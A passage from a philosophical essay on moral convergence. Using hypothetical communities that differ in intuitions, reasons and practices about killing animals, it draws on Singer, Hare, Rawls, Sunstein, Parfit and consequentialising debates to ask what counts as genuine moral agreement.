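Brun's work on reflective equilibrium supports the second premise. Someone who reaches equilibrium will probably hold some judgements only because her principles imply them, as a utilitarian might with a controversial claim that follows from utilitarianism. These judgements are not intuitions, but they are as much a part of her position as her other judgements. Brun also imagines a Kantian who has concluded that lying is always wrong, then faces a case where a lie seems permissible. He can decide that this intuition is misguided and leave it out of his position. The method could work even if nobody had moral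 intuitions, because people's starting commitments can come from perception, memory or testimony.

But Brun is describing how people justify moral beliefs, and he leaves open whether a good moral theory needs intuitions. Someone could accept his whole argument and still think that a person's values include whatever moves her. His argument therefore gives little support to the first premise.

### Singer's reasons for discounting some intuitions

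Peter Singer, an Australian moral philosopher, thinks some intuitions deserve no weight. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he starts from two trolley cases. Most people think you should divert a runaway trolley onto a side track but should not push a very large stranger off a footbridge to stop it, although either act kills one person to save five.

Many philosophers have looked for a principle that would justify both reactions. One candidate is that pushing the stranger uses him merely as a means, while diverting the trolley does not use anyone. But in another version of the case, the side track loops back towards the five, and only the body of a large man on the loop will stop the trolley. Diverting it then uses the man as a means, and most people still approve.

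The psychologist Joshua Greene asked instead what causes the reactions. He scanned people's brains while they judged such cases, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was "personal", like pushing someone, than when it was impersonal, like throwing a switch. People who approved of pushing took longer to answer than people who disapproved, as Greene had predicted would happen if they had to overcome an emotional response. Singer called these results preliminary, but thought they fitted an evolutionary explanation. On this explanation, we evolved strong emotional responses to violence like hitting, pushing and strangling because for most of human history people could only attack each other at close range. Killing someone by throwing a railway switch has only been possible for the last century or two. Singer thought the age of a method of killing has no moral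 importance, and concluded that there is very probably no morally relevant difference between the two trolley cases.

Slaughter with a knife is also close and bloody. If revulsion in A has a similar origin, people in B lack a reaction that was a poor guide. On Singer's view, this would not disadvantage them in ethics. He takes a moral theory to be an attempt to say what we ought to do, and one could reject all our common intuitions and still be better than its rivals.

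The philosopher Selim Berker replied that brain scans cannot show which factors are morally irrelevant. As Bedke explains, someone who says that it makes no difference whether you kill by pushing or by throwing a switch is relying on an intuition about what matters. Singer's argument therefore uses some intuitions to discount others. It would also have to leave intact the intuition that suffering is bad, because the judgement that A and B share depends on it. The argument therefore cannot show that intuitions in general are worthless, but the sufficiency argument only requires that reflection can overrule them. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* takes a similar middle position, giving intuitions a modest role while keeping reflective equilibrium. Singer does not object to a version of reflective equilibrium wide enough to let people reject all their ordinary moral beliefs, though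 he thinks it is then no longer a distinctive method.

### Hare's two levels

In the British philosopher R. M. Hare's theory, people who agree might even want to have different intuitions. *Moral Conflicts* (Hare 1978) distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles, such as "keep your promises", and feel guilty if they break them. They need these principles for the same reason drivers need habits. Nobody could drive safely while deciding afresh at each moment how to steer and brake.

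At the critical level, people examine the simple principles and settle conflicts between them without appealing to moral intuitions. A critical thinker describes the situation without naming anyone, then looks for a judgement she could accept in every situation exactly like it, including those where she is in someone else's place. Hare argued that only a judgement that does the best, all in all, for everyone involved would pass this test, so critical thinkers would reach the same judgements as utilitarians. If he was right, they would also agree with one another.

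If critical thinkers should train whichever intuitions work best, the right ones will depend on where people live. Suppose people in community A keep cows and are often tempted to eat one, while people in community B live among wild deer and regularly have to shoot injured ones to end their pain. Revulsion at killing animals would help people in A keep to their judgement, but might stop people in B from doing what both communities think right. The two communities could agree about everything at the critical level and still bring up their children to feel differently about killing.

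But one of Hare's own examples makes feelings harder to dismiss. He imagines hiding a woman in his luggage to get her out of East Germany and lying to the border guards. He would be quite sure that he ought to lie, yet he would feel guilty, and he thinks he would be morally worse if he felt no guilt. He also suggests that a person who feels guilty about lying thinks, in some sense of "ought", that he ought not to lie. By that reasoning, people in A and B agree about what they ought to do in one sense of "ought" and disagree in another.

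### Whether values are only what people endorse

Another of Hare's examples challenges the first premise. In the film *The Cruel Sea*, the commander of a warship drops depth charges on a submarine that would otherwise sink more ships, knowing that he will kill the survivors in the water. He does so in anguish, and Hare says we would think worse of him if he felt none. If a second commander made the same decision for the same reason but felt nothing, many people would say that the two men did not have quite the same values.

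The calm commander may count the survivors' deaths for less than he claims. If so, the two commanders do disagree, and his calm is evidence of it. We could find out by asking what risks he would have taken to save the men, or what he thinks he owes their families. If all his answers match the first commander's, the two differ only in how the same values affect them. That may be a serious difference in character, but it would be strange to call it a moral disagreement when they would answer every question the same way.

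According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reflective equilibrium, Lewis held that we have reached no real equilibrium if our official theories conflict with "what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room". A woman in B might argue against slaughter in a seminar, then watch her neighbours grilling sausages and find that she cannot help thinking they are doing nothing wrong. On Lewis's view she is not in equilibrium, so it would be premature to say that she shares A's judgement.

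Most people in B are not like her. A slaughter does not strike them as wrong, but that does not mean they think it is permissible. Even in her case, it matters whether her reaction at the grill reflects what she believes. Someone who knows the Müller-Lyer illusion still sees one line as longer, but she would cut two shelves to the same length if asked to match them to the lines. If the woman refuses a sausage and would vote to close the slaughterhouse, her reaction is like the illusion, and she can set it aside as Brun's Kantian did. If she eats the sausage and sees nothing to excuse, Lewis's remark applies to her. His test can rule out agreement that people express only in the seminar, but people in B can pass it without acquiring the intuition that people in A have.

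The test cannot make people agree either, because Lewis meant an equilibrium among one's own opinions. The University of Manchester (2017), in a note on one of Lewis's letters, describes his dispute with the philosopher Richard Cartwright about this. Lewis thought that some philosophical disputes cannot be resolved because the two sides have no agreed evidence or method for settling them. When Cartwright objected to treating philosophy as a matter of opinion, Lewis replied that one theory can have better credentials than another, but only in one's own judgement. What people cannot help thinking may also differ, so two people could each pass the test and still disagree.

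### Whether intuitions are the evidence

Intuitionists, who think that intuitions can justify moral beliefs without further argument, may object that the second premise gives intuitions too little weight. Huemer holds that, other things being equal, it is reasonable to assume that things are as they appear. An argument has force only if its premises seem true to the listener, so reasoning has to start from appearances. The argument about suffering would not have persuaded anyone in B to whom suffering seemed fine. On this view, people in A also have some evidence about slaughter that people in B lack.

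People can agree on a conclusion without having the same evidence for it. If one doctor hears the crackle in a patient's lungs and another sees only the X-ray, both may still conclude that the patient has pneumonia. Huemer himself says that a rational person need not believe everything that seems true to her. Garcia (2021), in *Intuitions in 21st-Century Moral Philosophy*, combines reflective equilibrium with Robert Audi's intuitionism. For Audi, an intuition is a firm belief that a person understands, did not infer, and does not hold because of a theory. Such a belief can still be false. Garcia argues that people can therefore start from intuitions and reject those that do not fit with more secure ones. So even an intuitionist can accept that reflection may overturn an intuition.

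Differences in intuition may still give people a reason to doubt their judgements. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong compares trusting a moral intuition that others do not share to picking one thermometer from a box of a hundred when you know that some are unreliable. Bedke thinks this overstates the problem, since we do not always stop trusting our eyes when someone reports seeing something different. Either way, the doubt is about whether A and B are right to agree, and it does not show that they disagree.

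The objection is stronger if emotions are a way of perceiving values. Christine Tappolet, for example, thinks that we could not discover facts about value without emotions. People in B would then be like a colour-blind person who has learnt from others that ripe strawberries are red. She agrees with everyone else about strawberries, but she might need help judging the colour of a fruit that nobody has described to her.

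### Pressure, children and new cases

Judgements may be easier to abandon when no feelings support them. Hare warned that people under stress tend to "cook" their critical thinking to suit their own interests, for instance by deciding that a lie will help them a lot and harm others little. He thought we have firm intuitions partly to prevent this. After a failed harvest, a man in B might decide that his neighbour's pig has had a happy life and will die instantly. A man in A could tell himself the same thing, but he would still have to overcome his revulsion before he killed the pig.

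The man in B could share A's judgement and still give in, just as someone can believe in keeping promises and still break one. People in B could also protect their judgement in other ways, for example by banning butchers. Strong feelings can make bad judgements last longer as well as good ones, even when people would no longer endorse them on reflection. Singer observes that people who no longer accept Christianity as a moral authority may still find it hard to get rid of the intuitions about suicide and euthanasia that they learnt from Christian parents and teachers.

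Teaching children raises a similar problem. Hare says that parents try to give their children feelings such as guilt about lying, although he does not think this is the distinctive part of moral education, since one can do much the same to a dog. Parents in B can teach the rule against killing animals and the argument for it. But without any feeling attached, the rule may become like the rules of thumb that engineers and navigators use to save time and thought, and can break without compunction. A child in B who stopped believing the argument would have little reason to keep the rule. A child in A who forgot the argument but kept the revulsion might avoid slaughterhouses all her life without being able to say what was wrong with them, or to answer a friend who thought that nothing was.

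The most serious difficulty is that people who share a judgement may still disagree about new cases. Suppose breeders produce a pig that cannot suffer. People in B see no objection to eating it, since suffering was their reason for giving up meat. People in A gave the same reason, but killing this pig still seems wrong to them. They might dismiss this reaction as a habit formed by thinking about ordinary pigs, and agree with B. Or they might take it as a sign that suffering was never their whole reason, and that killing an animal is also wrong because it takes away the animal's life.

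Hare would say that we cannot use intuitions trained on ordinary pigs to judge whether the difference matters, and that people in A should think critically about it. Huemer would let them treat the reaction as evidence, though they might have to reject it. If A and B follow different advice, they will disagree about the new pig although they agreed about every animal they had met. To prevent this, they would have to agree on how much weight to give an intuition that conflicts with their reasons, but they would not need the same intuitions. They could share judgements about familiar cases and still disagree about that weight.

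### The same feeling and opposite verdicts

The footbridge case can produce the reverse of the situation in A and B. Two women imagine pushing the stranger, and it seems equally wrong to both. The first trusts her reaction and concludes that pushing him is wrong. The second has read Singer, regards the reaction as an evolved response to close-up violence, and concludes that she should push. Bedke notes that people who start with the same intuitions can also end up with opposed moral theories after reflection.

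Neither woman has necessarily reasoned badly. In *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification*, Fanselow (2011) points out that we cannot reject a theory simply because it conflicts with an intuition. That inference needs a further premise, such as that every theory that conflicts with any intuition is false. Fanselow knows of no philosopher who accepts this, and he argues that our intuitions are not consistent with each other. He proposes that when beliefs conflict, a person should keep the one that contributes most to the coherence of her beliefs as a whole. The first woman may have many other beliefs about rights that support her verdict on the footbridge. If the second judges almost everything else by its consequences, the same verdict would be an exception among her beliefs. Both could follow Fanselow's advice and still disagree about whether to push.

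The two women may also agree that saving five lives counts in favour of pushing and that killing the stranger counts against it, and disagree only about which matters more. But they still give opposite answers about what to do, despite the feeling they share. It would be odd to say that they had converged on the footbridge case while people in A and B had failed to converge on meat.

A shared intuition about a case is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for convergence on it. People who share an intuition can disagree about whether to trust it, and people in A and B can reach the same considered judgement for the same reason without sharing one. If Huemer is right, though, each community must find something intuitive for the argument to persuade them at all. A shared judgement and a shared reason are enough for A and B to have converged on killing the animals they know, provided that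 both communities still believe what they said in the seminar after they leave it. Whether they would agree about the pig that cannot suffer depends on whether people in A decide to trust their revulsion.

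## The same moral verdicts for different reasons

People in communities A and C both judge that killing animals for food is wrong, A because the animals suffer and C because killing makes the killer callous. Immanuel Kant's view resembled C's. He thought that we owe nothing directly to animals, but that a person who is cruel to them also becomes callous towards other people.

In law and politics, people often agree on verdicts without agreeing on the reasons for them. Whether this counts as moral convergence depends on how much of a moral view consists of its reasons, and on whether the different reasons will keep supporting the same verdicts.

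### A commission that agreed about cases

From 1974 to 1978, the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects studied the ethics of experiments on people. Congress asked its eleven members, five of them scientists and the rest lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists, to recommend when researchers could use vulnerable subjects such as young children and prisoners. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked with the Commission, recalls in *Equity and Principles* (1982) that many onlookers expected the members' opinions to clash. Instead, the commissioners came close to agreement on almost everything, including quite detailed recommendations, and never split into scientists against non-scientists.

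According to Toulmin, the commissioners could agree on recommendations as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. A commissioner unsure about drawing blood from a healthy five-year-old, for example, could ask how it differed from drawing blood from a sick child who needed the test, or from a healthy adult who had consented. The commissioners diverged only when they asked which principles justified their recommendations, because the Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones.

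Toulmin and Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, later defended this way of reasoning in *The Abuse of Casuistry*. Casuistry is the practice of settling moral questions by comparing cases. A review of the book quotes their view that moral understanding lies mainly in recognising clear examples of cruelty, kindness or lying, which even a small child can do.

Toulmin noticed that the commissioners were surer of their particular judgements than of their principles, and concluded that the principles added no support to the judgements. He suspected that people cite principles mainly to connect their moral judgements with other commitments, such as their religion. If he was right, we can learn something about each community's general outlook from the different reasons in A and C, but rather little about its ethics.

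The conclusion is hasty. An engineer can be surer that a bridge will stand than of the theory that explains why, and still need the theory to design the next bridge. Similarly, the commissioners' principles may have had little effect on the cases they had already settled but still have affected how they would judge others.

The commissioners agreed on principles as well as cases. Congress had asked them to identify the basic principles of research ethics, and the philosopher Tom Beauchamp describes the three they published in the Belmont Report in 1978. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits, and justice governs the choice of subjects. A Catholic and a humanist could accept all three and disagree only about why persons deserve respect.

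So whether people have the same reason can depend on how far we trace their reasons. People in A and C give different reasons for condemning slaughter, but if asked why callousness is bad, people in C might answer that callous people make others suffer. They would then agree with people in A that suffering is bad, but disagree about whose suffering makes slaughter wrong.

### Maritain and the Universal Declaration

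The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain thought that nations could agree about human rights for different reasons. In an address to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, included in *The Range of Reason*, he argued that people with irreconcilable philosophies could still share convictions about how to act. He was certain that his own justification of human rights was the only one solidly based on truth, and he expected others to be as certain of theirs. In his view, a Christian and a rationalist could write a democratic charter together while still arguing about what justified it.

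Maritain still called it essential to know which of the two had the right justification. He claimed only that neither could demand that the other accept his justification before they acted together. The Catholic Herald quotes the best-known version of the idea, from his later book *Man and the State*. In it, people of opposed ideologies who had drafted a list of rights explain that "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why".

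Writers often cite this remark in connection with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN adopted in December 1948, but the philosophers UNESCO consulted had less to do with the Declaration than this suggests. The anthropologist Mark Goodale tells the history in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). In spring 1947 UNESCO sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires on the basis of human rights to thinkers, politicians and institutions, and received about sixty replies. A committee of experts summarised them in a report for the UN Commission on Human Rights, which was preparing the Declaration. Most of the commission's members apparently did not know about the survey. They voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, against using the report in the drafting or even sending it to member states.

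The replies were not unanimous either. The poet and art historian Herbert Read answered that rights and freedoms did not seem to him to exist on a universal scale. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce thought that critics had already destroyed the theory of natural rights behind earlier declarations. In 1949 UNESCO published 30 responses, with an introduction by Maritain. Goodale's *Letters to the Contrary* adds 22 more from the archives, along with letters from people who refused to take part. One of those who refused, Morris Ernst, a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, thought the time for general resolutions about liberty was over. Some scholars have treated the survey as proof that every culture contains the principles of human rights, which Goodale considers implausible.

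This history does not undermine Maritain's point that people can endorse the same right for incompatible reasons. But his anecdote is about people who had already agreed on a list of rights, so we cannot infer from it how many others would have agreed.

### Agreements without a complete theory

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) gives a general account of such cases in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. He describes people in legal disputes who agree on a result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, but not on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more particular. Suppose a judge from A and a judge from C try a man who left his cows without food for a week. Both can convict him because he had a duty to feed them and did not. The judges need not decide whether the law protects cows for their own sake or to keep farmers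 from becoming brutal.

Sunstein thinks that such agreements make a society more stable and allow people who differ to show each other respect. In the lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he extends the idea from law to democratic discussion. They open with a passage in which John Stuart Mill observes that people with different ultimate standards often agree about secondary ends. Mill, a utilitarian, thought happiness was too complex to pursue except through secondary ends.

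People can also agree on an abstract principle but disagree about particular cases. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreement on particular practices from agreement on abstract formulas such as "freedom of speech", which people need when they write a constitution. The Universal Declaration consists largely of such formulas, while the National Commission mostly settled particular questions.

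People who agree on a formula can disagree about how to apply it, and people who agree about one case for different reasons can disagree about the next. A and D could both sign a declaration against cruelty to animals and still disagree about whether a slaughterhouse is cruel. The two judges agree about the starved cows, but might disagree about a man who let his cows starve because he was in hospital and forgot to tell anyone. A judge who thinks the law is meant to prevent brutality could excuse him because he showed none, while a judge who thinks it is meant to protect cows could condemn him because his cows needed protection as much as any others.

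Leaving theory out has drawbacks even when everyone accepts the result. *The Value of Consensus* (Benjamin, 1995) describes a US presidential commission on medical ethics whose staff wanted its report to recognise a right to health care. Most of the commissioners did not, so the report referred instead to society's obligation to provide access to care. Either phrase could justify the same clinics, but Ronald Bayer objected that the change deprived badly served patients of the most powerful language for making demands. Someone with a right to treatment can complain that others have wronged her if she does not get it, but if society only has an obligation to provide it, she may have to wait for the powerful to recognise that obligation. Another critic, Baruch Brody, thought the commission should have set out the rival theories of justice and asked the public to choose.

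### Overlapping consensus and modus vivendi

Rawls's overlapping consensus is a more demanding kind of agreement. People with different religions and philosophies all accept the same political principles of justice, and each regards them as morally right from within their own doctrine. One citizen might support the principles because of her faith, another because of Kant's moral theory and a third because of Mill's. Benjamin also applies the term to the National Commission, although Rawls meant it for the basic principles of a society. Benjamin distinguishes it from "complete consensus", where people also share their supporting arguments, and from compromise, where they endorse a policy they still think is partly mistaken.

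Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power does. His example of a modus vivendi was the toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, and they tolerated each other only because neither could win. People in an overlapping consensus would keep to their shared principles even if their own group came to dominate, because weakness was not their reason for accepting those principles.

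Suppose A, C and D sign a treaty against slaughter, but D signs only because the other two buy its lentils. If C doubles in size, A has nothing to fear from it, because people in C think slaughter is wrong however many of them there are. D has only made a bargain, and may well reopen its slaughterhouses if it finds another market for its lentils. By Rawls's test, A and C have something better than a truce, although their reasons differ as much as before.

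Rawls thought an overlapping consensus would be stable for several reasons. People who grow up under just institutions tend to acquire a sense of justice. Their religious or philosophical doctrines then give them further reasons to support those institutions, or at least no reasons strong enough to outweigh the ones they already have. When they see that others support the institutions too, they need not fear that others will exploit their cooperation. Rawls also thought a modus vivendi could develop into an overlapping consensus, because most people's doctrines are loose enough that they can come to value an arrangement for itself and adjust the doctrine later if they notice a conflict.

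Critics have raised three objections to this argument. Jürgen Habermas asked whether an overlapping consensus helps to justify the principles or shows only that people accept them. Acceptance alone would explain social peace without showing that the principles deserve support. Gerald Gaus argued that reasonable people disagree about justice as deeply as they do about religion, so their doctrines may not overlap on any one conception of justice. In his later work, Rawls allowed for a family of liberal conceptions rather than one. John Thrasher and Kevin Vallier argued that citizens in Rawls's society assure each other of their loyalty by reasoning in shared terms, and that this assurance is fragile in a diverse democracy, where many people will reason in other ways.

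When people agree for different reasons, a discovery can also undermine one side's reason and leave the other's intact. If psychologists found that slaughterhouse workers were no more callous than bakers, people in C would lose their reason for condemning slaughter, and those in A would not. That finding could end the agreement between A and C but not the one between A and B, who share a reason. But A and B could lose their reason together. If someone convinced both that farm animals do not suffer, only C would still object to killing them. People in a country with all three communities would therefore be less likely to change their minds all at once than people in a country with only A and B.

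The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor proposed overlapping consensus as a model for human rights. In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, Taylor (1996) describes a consensus in which civilisations would agree on norms of conduct while disagreeing about why they were right. *A World Consensus on Human Rights?*, in Dissent, adds that people would be content to live with this agreement, undisturbed by their deeper differences. Maritain's Christian and rationalist go on fighting about justifications, so they would not quite meet Taylor's description, though they might keep the charter just as faithfully.

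### Whether a law needs shared reasons

A related dispute concerns public reason, the idea that a law is legitimate only if it can be justified to every reasonable person who has to obey it. On "consensus" views, the justification must use reasons that citizens share, or at least could share. On "convergence" views, which Gaus and Vallier defend, citizens may have different reasons, as long as each has a good enough one. Here "convergence" is a technical term for different reasons supporting a single law, which is much narrower than moral convergence.

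Rawls is closer to the consensus side than his idea of an overlapping consensus might suggest. Under that idea, citizens can accept principles of justice for their own religious or philosophical reasons. But he thought that when they argue about constitutional fundamentals, they should be able to defend their position with political values that others can also accept, such as equal liberty.

Suppose A and C form one country and propose to ban slaughter. If people in C deny that animal suffering matters in itself, and people in A don't believe that butchers become callous, neither reason can justify the ban on a strict consensus view. On a convergence view, animal suffering justifies the ban to people in A, and butchers' callousness justifies it to people in C. If D joins the country, the ban fails on both views unless people in D have their own reason to accept it.

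Jonathan Quong, who defends a consensus view, objects that convergence conflicts with sincerity. A politician from C who thinks animal suffering is irrelevant cannot honestly cite it to voters in A to justify the ban. A convergence theorist can reply that the politician need not cite it, because the voters already have that reason and can see for themselves that it supports the ban. Vallier asks only that a reason be intelligible, meaning that other people can see how it counts as a reason by the standards of the person who holds it.

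Private reasons can block laws as well as support them. If a religious minority must sacrifice a goat every spring and objects to a law banning the practice, a consensus theorist can set the objection aside because other citizens do not share it. For Gaus and Vallier, the objection may defeat the ban. Their view therefore makes it easier both to find support for a law and to veto one.

This dispute is about when a state may use force, so a convergence theorist who thinks the ban is legitimate has not shown that A and C share values. Courts would also have to interpret the ban. If it forbids "cruel slaughter" and a butcher claims that his method is not cruel, the court will probably ask what the legislature was trying to prevent, but half of the legislators were trying to prevent pain and the other half callousness.

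### Turning a rival theory into a ranking of outcomes

A and C agree about the slaughter they have met so far. Two moral theories could agree much more completely by giving the same verdict in every possible case, in which case philosophers call them extensionally equivalent. Jamie Dreier and Douglas Portmore have argued that every plausible moral theory is extensionally equivalent to some version of consequentialism, the view that an act is permitted if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Finding that version is called consequentialising, and it involves taking the rival theory's verdicts and constructing a ranking of outcomes that places those of the permitted acts highest.

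Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, state the task formally. Let K be a situation in which someone has to choose, [K] the set of options available in it, and R(K) the options that the theory permits. To consequentialise the theory, one needs a relation ≽, read as "at least as good as", such that in every situation

R(K) = {x in [K] : x ≽ y for every y in [K]}.

In words, the permitted options are those that are at least as good as every available alternative.

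In an example from Bernard Williams, a captain is about to shoot ten prisoners, but offers to let the other nine go if Jim, a visitor, shoots one of them. A theory that simply minimises deaths requires Jim to shoot, while one that forbids killing requires him to refuse, although ten people will then die. To consequentialise the prohibition, we have to rank "the captain kills ten" as a better outcome than "Jim kills one".

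Now suppose the captain faces the same two outcomes. He can kill the ten himself or stand back while Jim kills one. The prohibition forbids him to kill the ten, so "Jim kills one" now has to rank higher.

| Who is choosing | What the prohibition requires | Outcome that must rank higher |
|---|---|---|
| Jim | Refuse to shoot | The captain kills ten |
| The captain | Do not shoot the ten | Jim kills one |

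Because no single ranking can do both, Dreier and Portmore let the ranking depend on who is choosing. An outcome in which Jim kills is especially bad relative to Jim, and one in which the captain kills is especially bad relative to the captain. A consequentialist can then tell each of them to do what the prohibition requires.

Some theories do not fit a single ranking of options, even one relative to the agent. In an example that Dietrich and List take from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest never takes the biggest slice of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small slice, she may take the medium or the small one, so those two must be equally good. If the big slice has gone, the medium slice is the biggest left and she may take only the small one, so the small slice must be better than the medium. No single ranking can include both results, and making the ranking relative to the guest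 does not help, because she is the same person in both cases.

A defender of the equivalence claim could describe the options more fully. "Taking the medium slice when a bigger one is there" and "taking the biggest slice left" would then be different options and could be ranked differently. Dietrich and List agree that this always works if one includes the whole situation in each option. But then no option ever occurs in two situations, so the ranking only restates the theory's verdicts.

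They may be too strict about richer descriptions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that people do care whether taking a biscuit would be polite, and that politeness is not a property of the biscuit. A description that mentions politeness but leaves out the colour of the plates is still informative, since many situations can share it. So the equivalence claim is trivial if outcomes can be described in any way, and false if the descriptions can mention only slices of cake. Between these extremes, its truth depends on which features of a situation can reasonably count as part of an outcome, and consequentialists and their opponents have long disagreed about that.

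### Whether theories with the same verdicts still disagree

Suppose consequentialising works for the prohibition on killing. One woman refuses to kill because killing is forbidden. Her sister refuses because, relative to her, an outcome in which she kills is worse than any alternative. They would do the same thing in every possible situation. Dreier thinks the difference between them matters little. Portmore also defends the equivalence claim, but he thinks the sisters hold different theories because a moral theory is supposed to specify what makes acts right.

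Dietrich and List compare the dispute to one in the philosophy of science. W. V. Quine argued that rival scientific theories could fit all the same observations. People who regard theories as instruments for prediction see little reason to prefer one such rival to another, while realists think that at most one of them describes the world correctly. Similarly, someone who wants only instructions from a moral theory can treat the sisters' theories as the same. Dietrich and List side with Portmore, at least for anyone who thinks moral reasons matter.

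They represent a theory by which properties of an option matter in a given situation and which sets of properties outweigh which others. Together these determine what is permitted, but different properties and weights can produce the same verdicts. They prove, for instance, that every relativist theory that fits their framework has a universalist counterpart with exactly the same verdicts. Imagine a relativist who thinks that what matters when people greet each other is bowing in Japan and shaking hands in France. A universalist can hold that what matters everywhere is following the local custom. The two will always agree about how to greet someone, but only the relativist believes that what matters varies between countries.

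A and C are much easier to separate than the relativist and the universalist. Ordinary slaughter has both of the properties that A and C care about, so their verdicts match, but other killings might not have both.

People whose theories give the same verdict in every possible case may still come to act differently, because an argument can undermine one person's reasons without affecting the other's. The sister who ranks outcomes might read a convincing proof that nothing can be good or bad "relative to" a person. She would then have to revise her theory, and might conclude that Jim should shoot. The same proof would not affect the other sister's reason, so the two could end up disagreeing.

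### Parfit's three theories

Derek Parfit hoped for this kind of agreement between theories that people actually hold. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three traditions coincide. The first is rule consequentialism, on which we should follow the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. The second is a Kantian theory, on which we should follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept. The third is Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Parfit combined the three into what he called the Triple Theory, and compared the defenders of these traditions to people climbing the same mountain from different sides.

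The main argument starts from the Kantian theory:

1. We should follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept.
2. People can rationally choose whatever they have sufficient reason to choose.
3. Some set of principles would make things go best, so from an impartial point of view everyone has the strongest reason to choose it.
4. Nobody has personal reasons strong enough to make that choice irrational.
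5. There is no significantly worse set that everyone would also have sufficient reason to choose.
6. So the Kantian theory selects the same principles as rule consequentialism.

Parfit then argued that if these are the only principles everyone could rationally choose, nobody could reasonably reject them, which brings in Scanlon's theory.

The fourth step looks doubtful if the best principles would let someone die to save five strangers. Parfit replied that a person may have sufficient reason to give up her life for several others, even if she also has sufficient reason not to. Susan Wolf questioned the fifth step in her commentary on the book, suggesting that people might rationally prefer principles that protect their control over their own bodies and lives, even if more people would die as a result. If everyone could rationally choose such principles, the Kantian theory no longer singles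 out the ones that make things go best, and the theories may imply different verdicts about pushing the stranger off the footbridge.

A rule consequentialist could restore the agreement by counting control over one's own life as part of what makes things go well. But that comes close to consequentialising, because he would be adjusting his idea of a good outcome until it produced the Kantian's verdicts. Dietrich and List remark that one can accept Parfit's general point, that different theories can reach the same verdicts, without accepting his example.

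Even if the argument succeeds, many consequentialists would not accept the convergence it proposes. Singer judges each act by its own consequences, and so may approve of an act that the best general principles forbid. Parfit also expected people to agree for the most part under ideal conditions, but he was comparing the versions of the theories that he thought best. Showing that those versions coincide does not by itself show that the people who now call themselves Kantians and consequentialists agree.

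### The next case

A and C have agreed about every killing they have considered. Then a breeder offers both communities the pig that cannot suffer.

If people in A follow the reason they gave rather than their revulsion, they should permit the killing. People in C should forbid it if cutting a pig's throat makes the person who does it callous, whether or not the pig feels anything. The disagreement would be reversed if a machine killed ordinary pigs painfully in a building that nobody enters, and running it made nobody callous. People in A should then forbid the killing, and people in C should permit it.

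| Killing | The animal suffers | The killer becomes callous | A's reason implies | C's reason implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pig, by hand | Yes | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Pig that cannot suffer, by hand | No | Yes | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Ordinary pig, by machine | Yes | No | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Pig that cannot suffer, by machine | No | No | Permitted | Permitted |

Until the breeder and the engineer arrived, both communities had encountered only the kind of killing in the top row. They could have discussed any number of such killings without finding out that they disagreed.

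Agreement on a list of cases can be weak evidence of wider agreement. If cases are strings of yes/no answers, as in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, n questions give 2^n cases. Suppose two people agree on m of them. Each remaining case could be either permitted or forbidden, so 2^(2^n − m) complete sets of verdicts fit what they have agreed on. With five questions, agreement on 20 of the 32 cases still leaves 4,096 possible sets of verdicts.

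Most of those sets would be too arbitrary for anyone to hold. Simple principles rule out nearly all of them, so agreement about past cases is usually some evidence of agreement about the next one. But A's and C's principles are both simple, and both fit the verdicts they share. To find out whether two communities will continue to agree, it is more useful to ask about a few cases in which their reasons support different verdicts than about many in which they support the same one.

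Abortion may have been such a case for the people Toulmin worked with. A Catholic and a humanist can both want to protect a five-year-old in a medical experiment because both regard her as a person with interests of her own, but they may disagree about whether an embryo is a person. Toulmin blamed the deadlock over abortion on people who insisted on arguing from unqualified principles, and pointed out that Aquinas and the common law had both drawn finer distinctions. Insisting on such principles may well have made the dispute worse, but even people who reasoned patiently from case to case could find that their reasons for protecting the child led them to different conclusions about the embryo.

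A new case need not end the agreement. People in C hold a view about psychology, so they could study whether butchers who know that a pig feels nothing become callous. If the butchers do not, C's reason would lead it to permit the killing, as A's does. A and C might also look for a narrower reason that both accept, as Sunstein's judges do, and find one that covers the new pig. But they cannot infer from their past verdicts that they will agree about it. People in A and B have a better basis for that inference, because they share a reason as well as a verdict.

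## The same actions without the same moral judgements

People in community D gave up meat because plant food became cheaper, and they see nothing wrong with killing animals. They eat the same food as people in community A, but the two communities would react differently if a butcher opened a shop. People in A would try to close it on moral grounds, while people in D would only think that opening it was a bad business decision.

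Whether societies that act alike also agree morally depends on why they act alike. This is easy to overlook because much of what we can observe about other societies is their conduct.

### Force and fear

Forethought describes how the Mormon Church's conduct came to match its neighbours' under pressure. Polygamy was a defining practice of the church in the nineteenth century, and the US federal government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, reported a revelation that it should prohibit plural marriage, and the church did so.

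Mormons and other Americans then had the same rule about marriage but probably viewed it differently. A Mormon who believed in the revelation might sincerely have judged from then on that new plural marriages were forbidden because God had withdrawn permission. He could still have been proud that his father had four wives.

Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so their judgements eventually changed too, though not necessarily because anyone persuaded them. Everyone who was an adult in 1890 has since died, and their descendants grew up in a church that forbade the practice. People who continued to believe in plural marriage could leave, and some breakaway groups still practise it. A community's prevailing judgement can therefore change through births, deaths and departures, even if no individual changes their mind.

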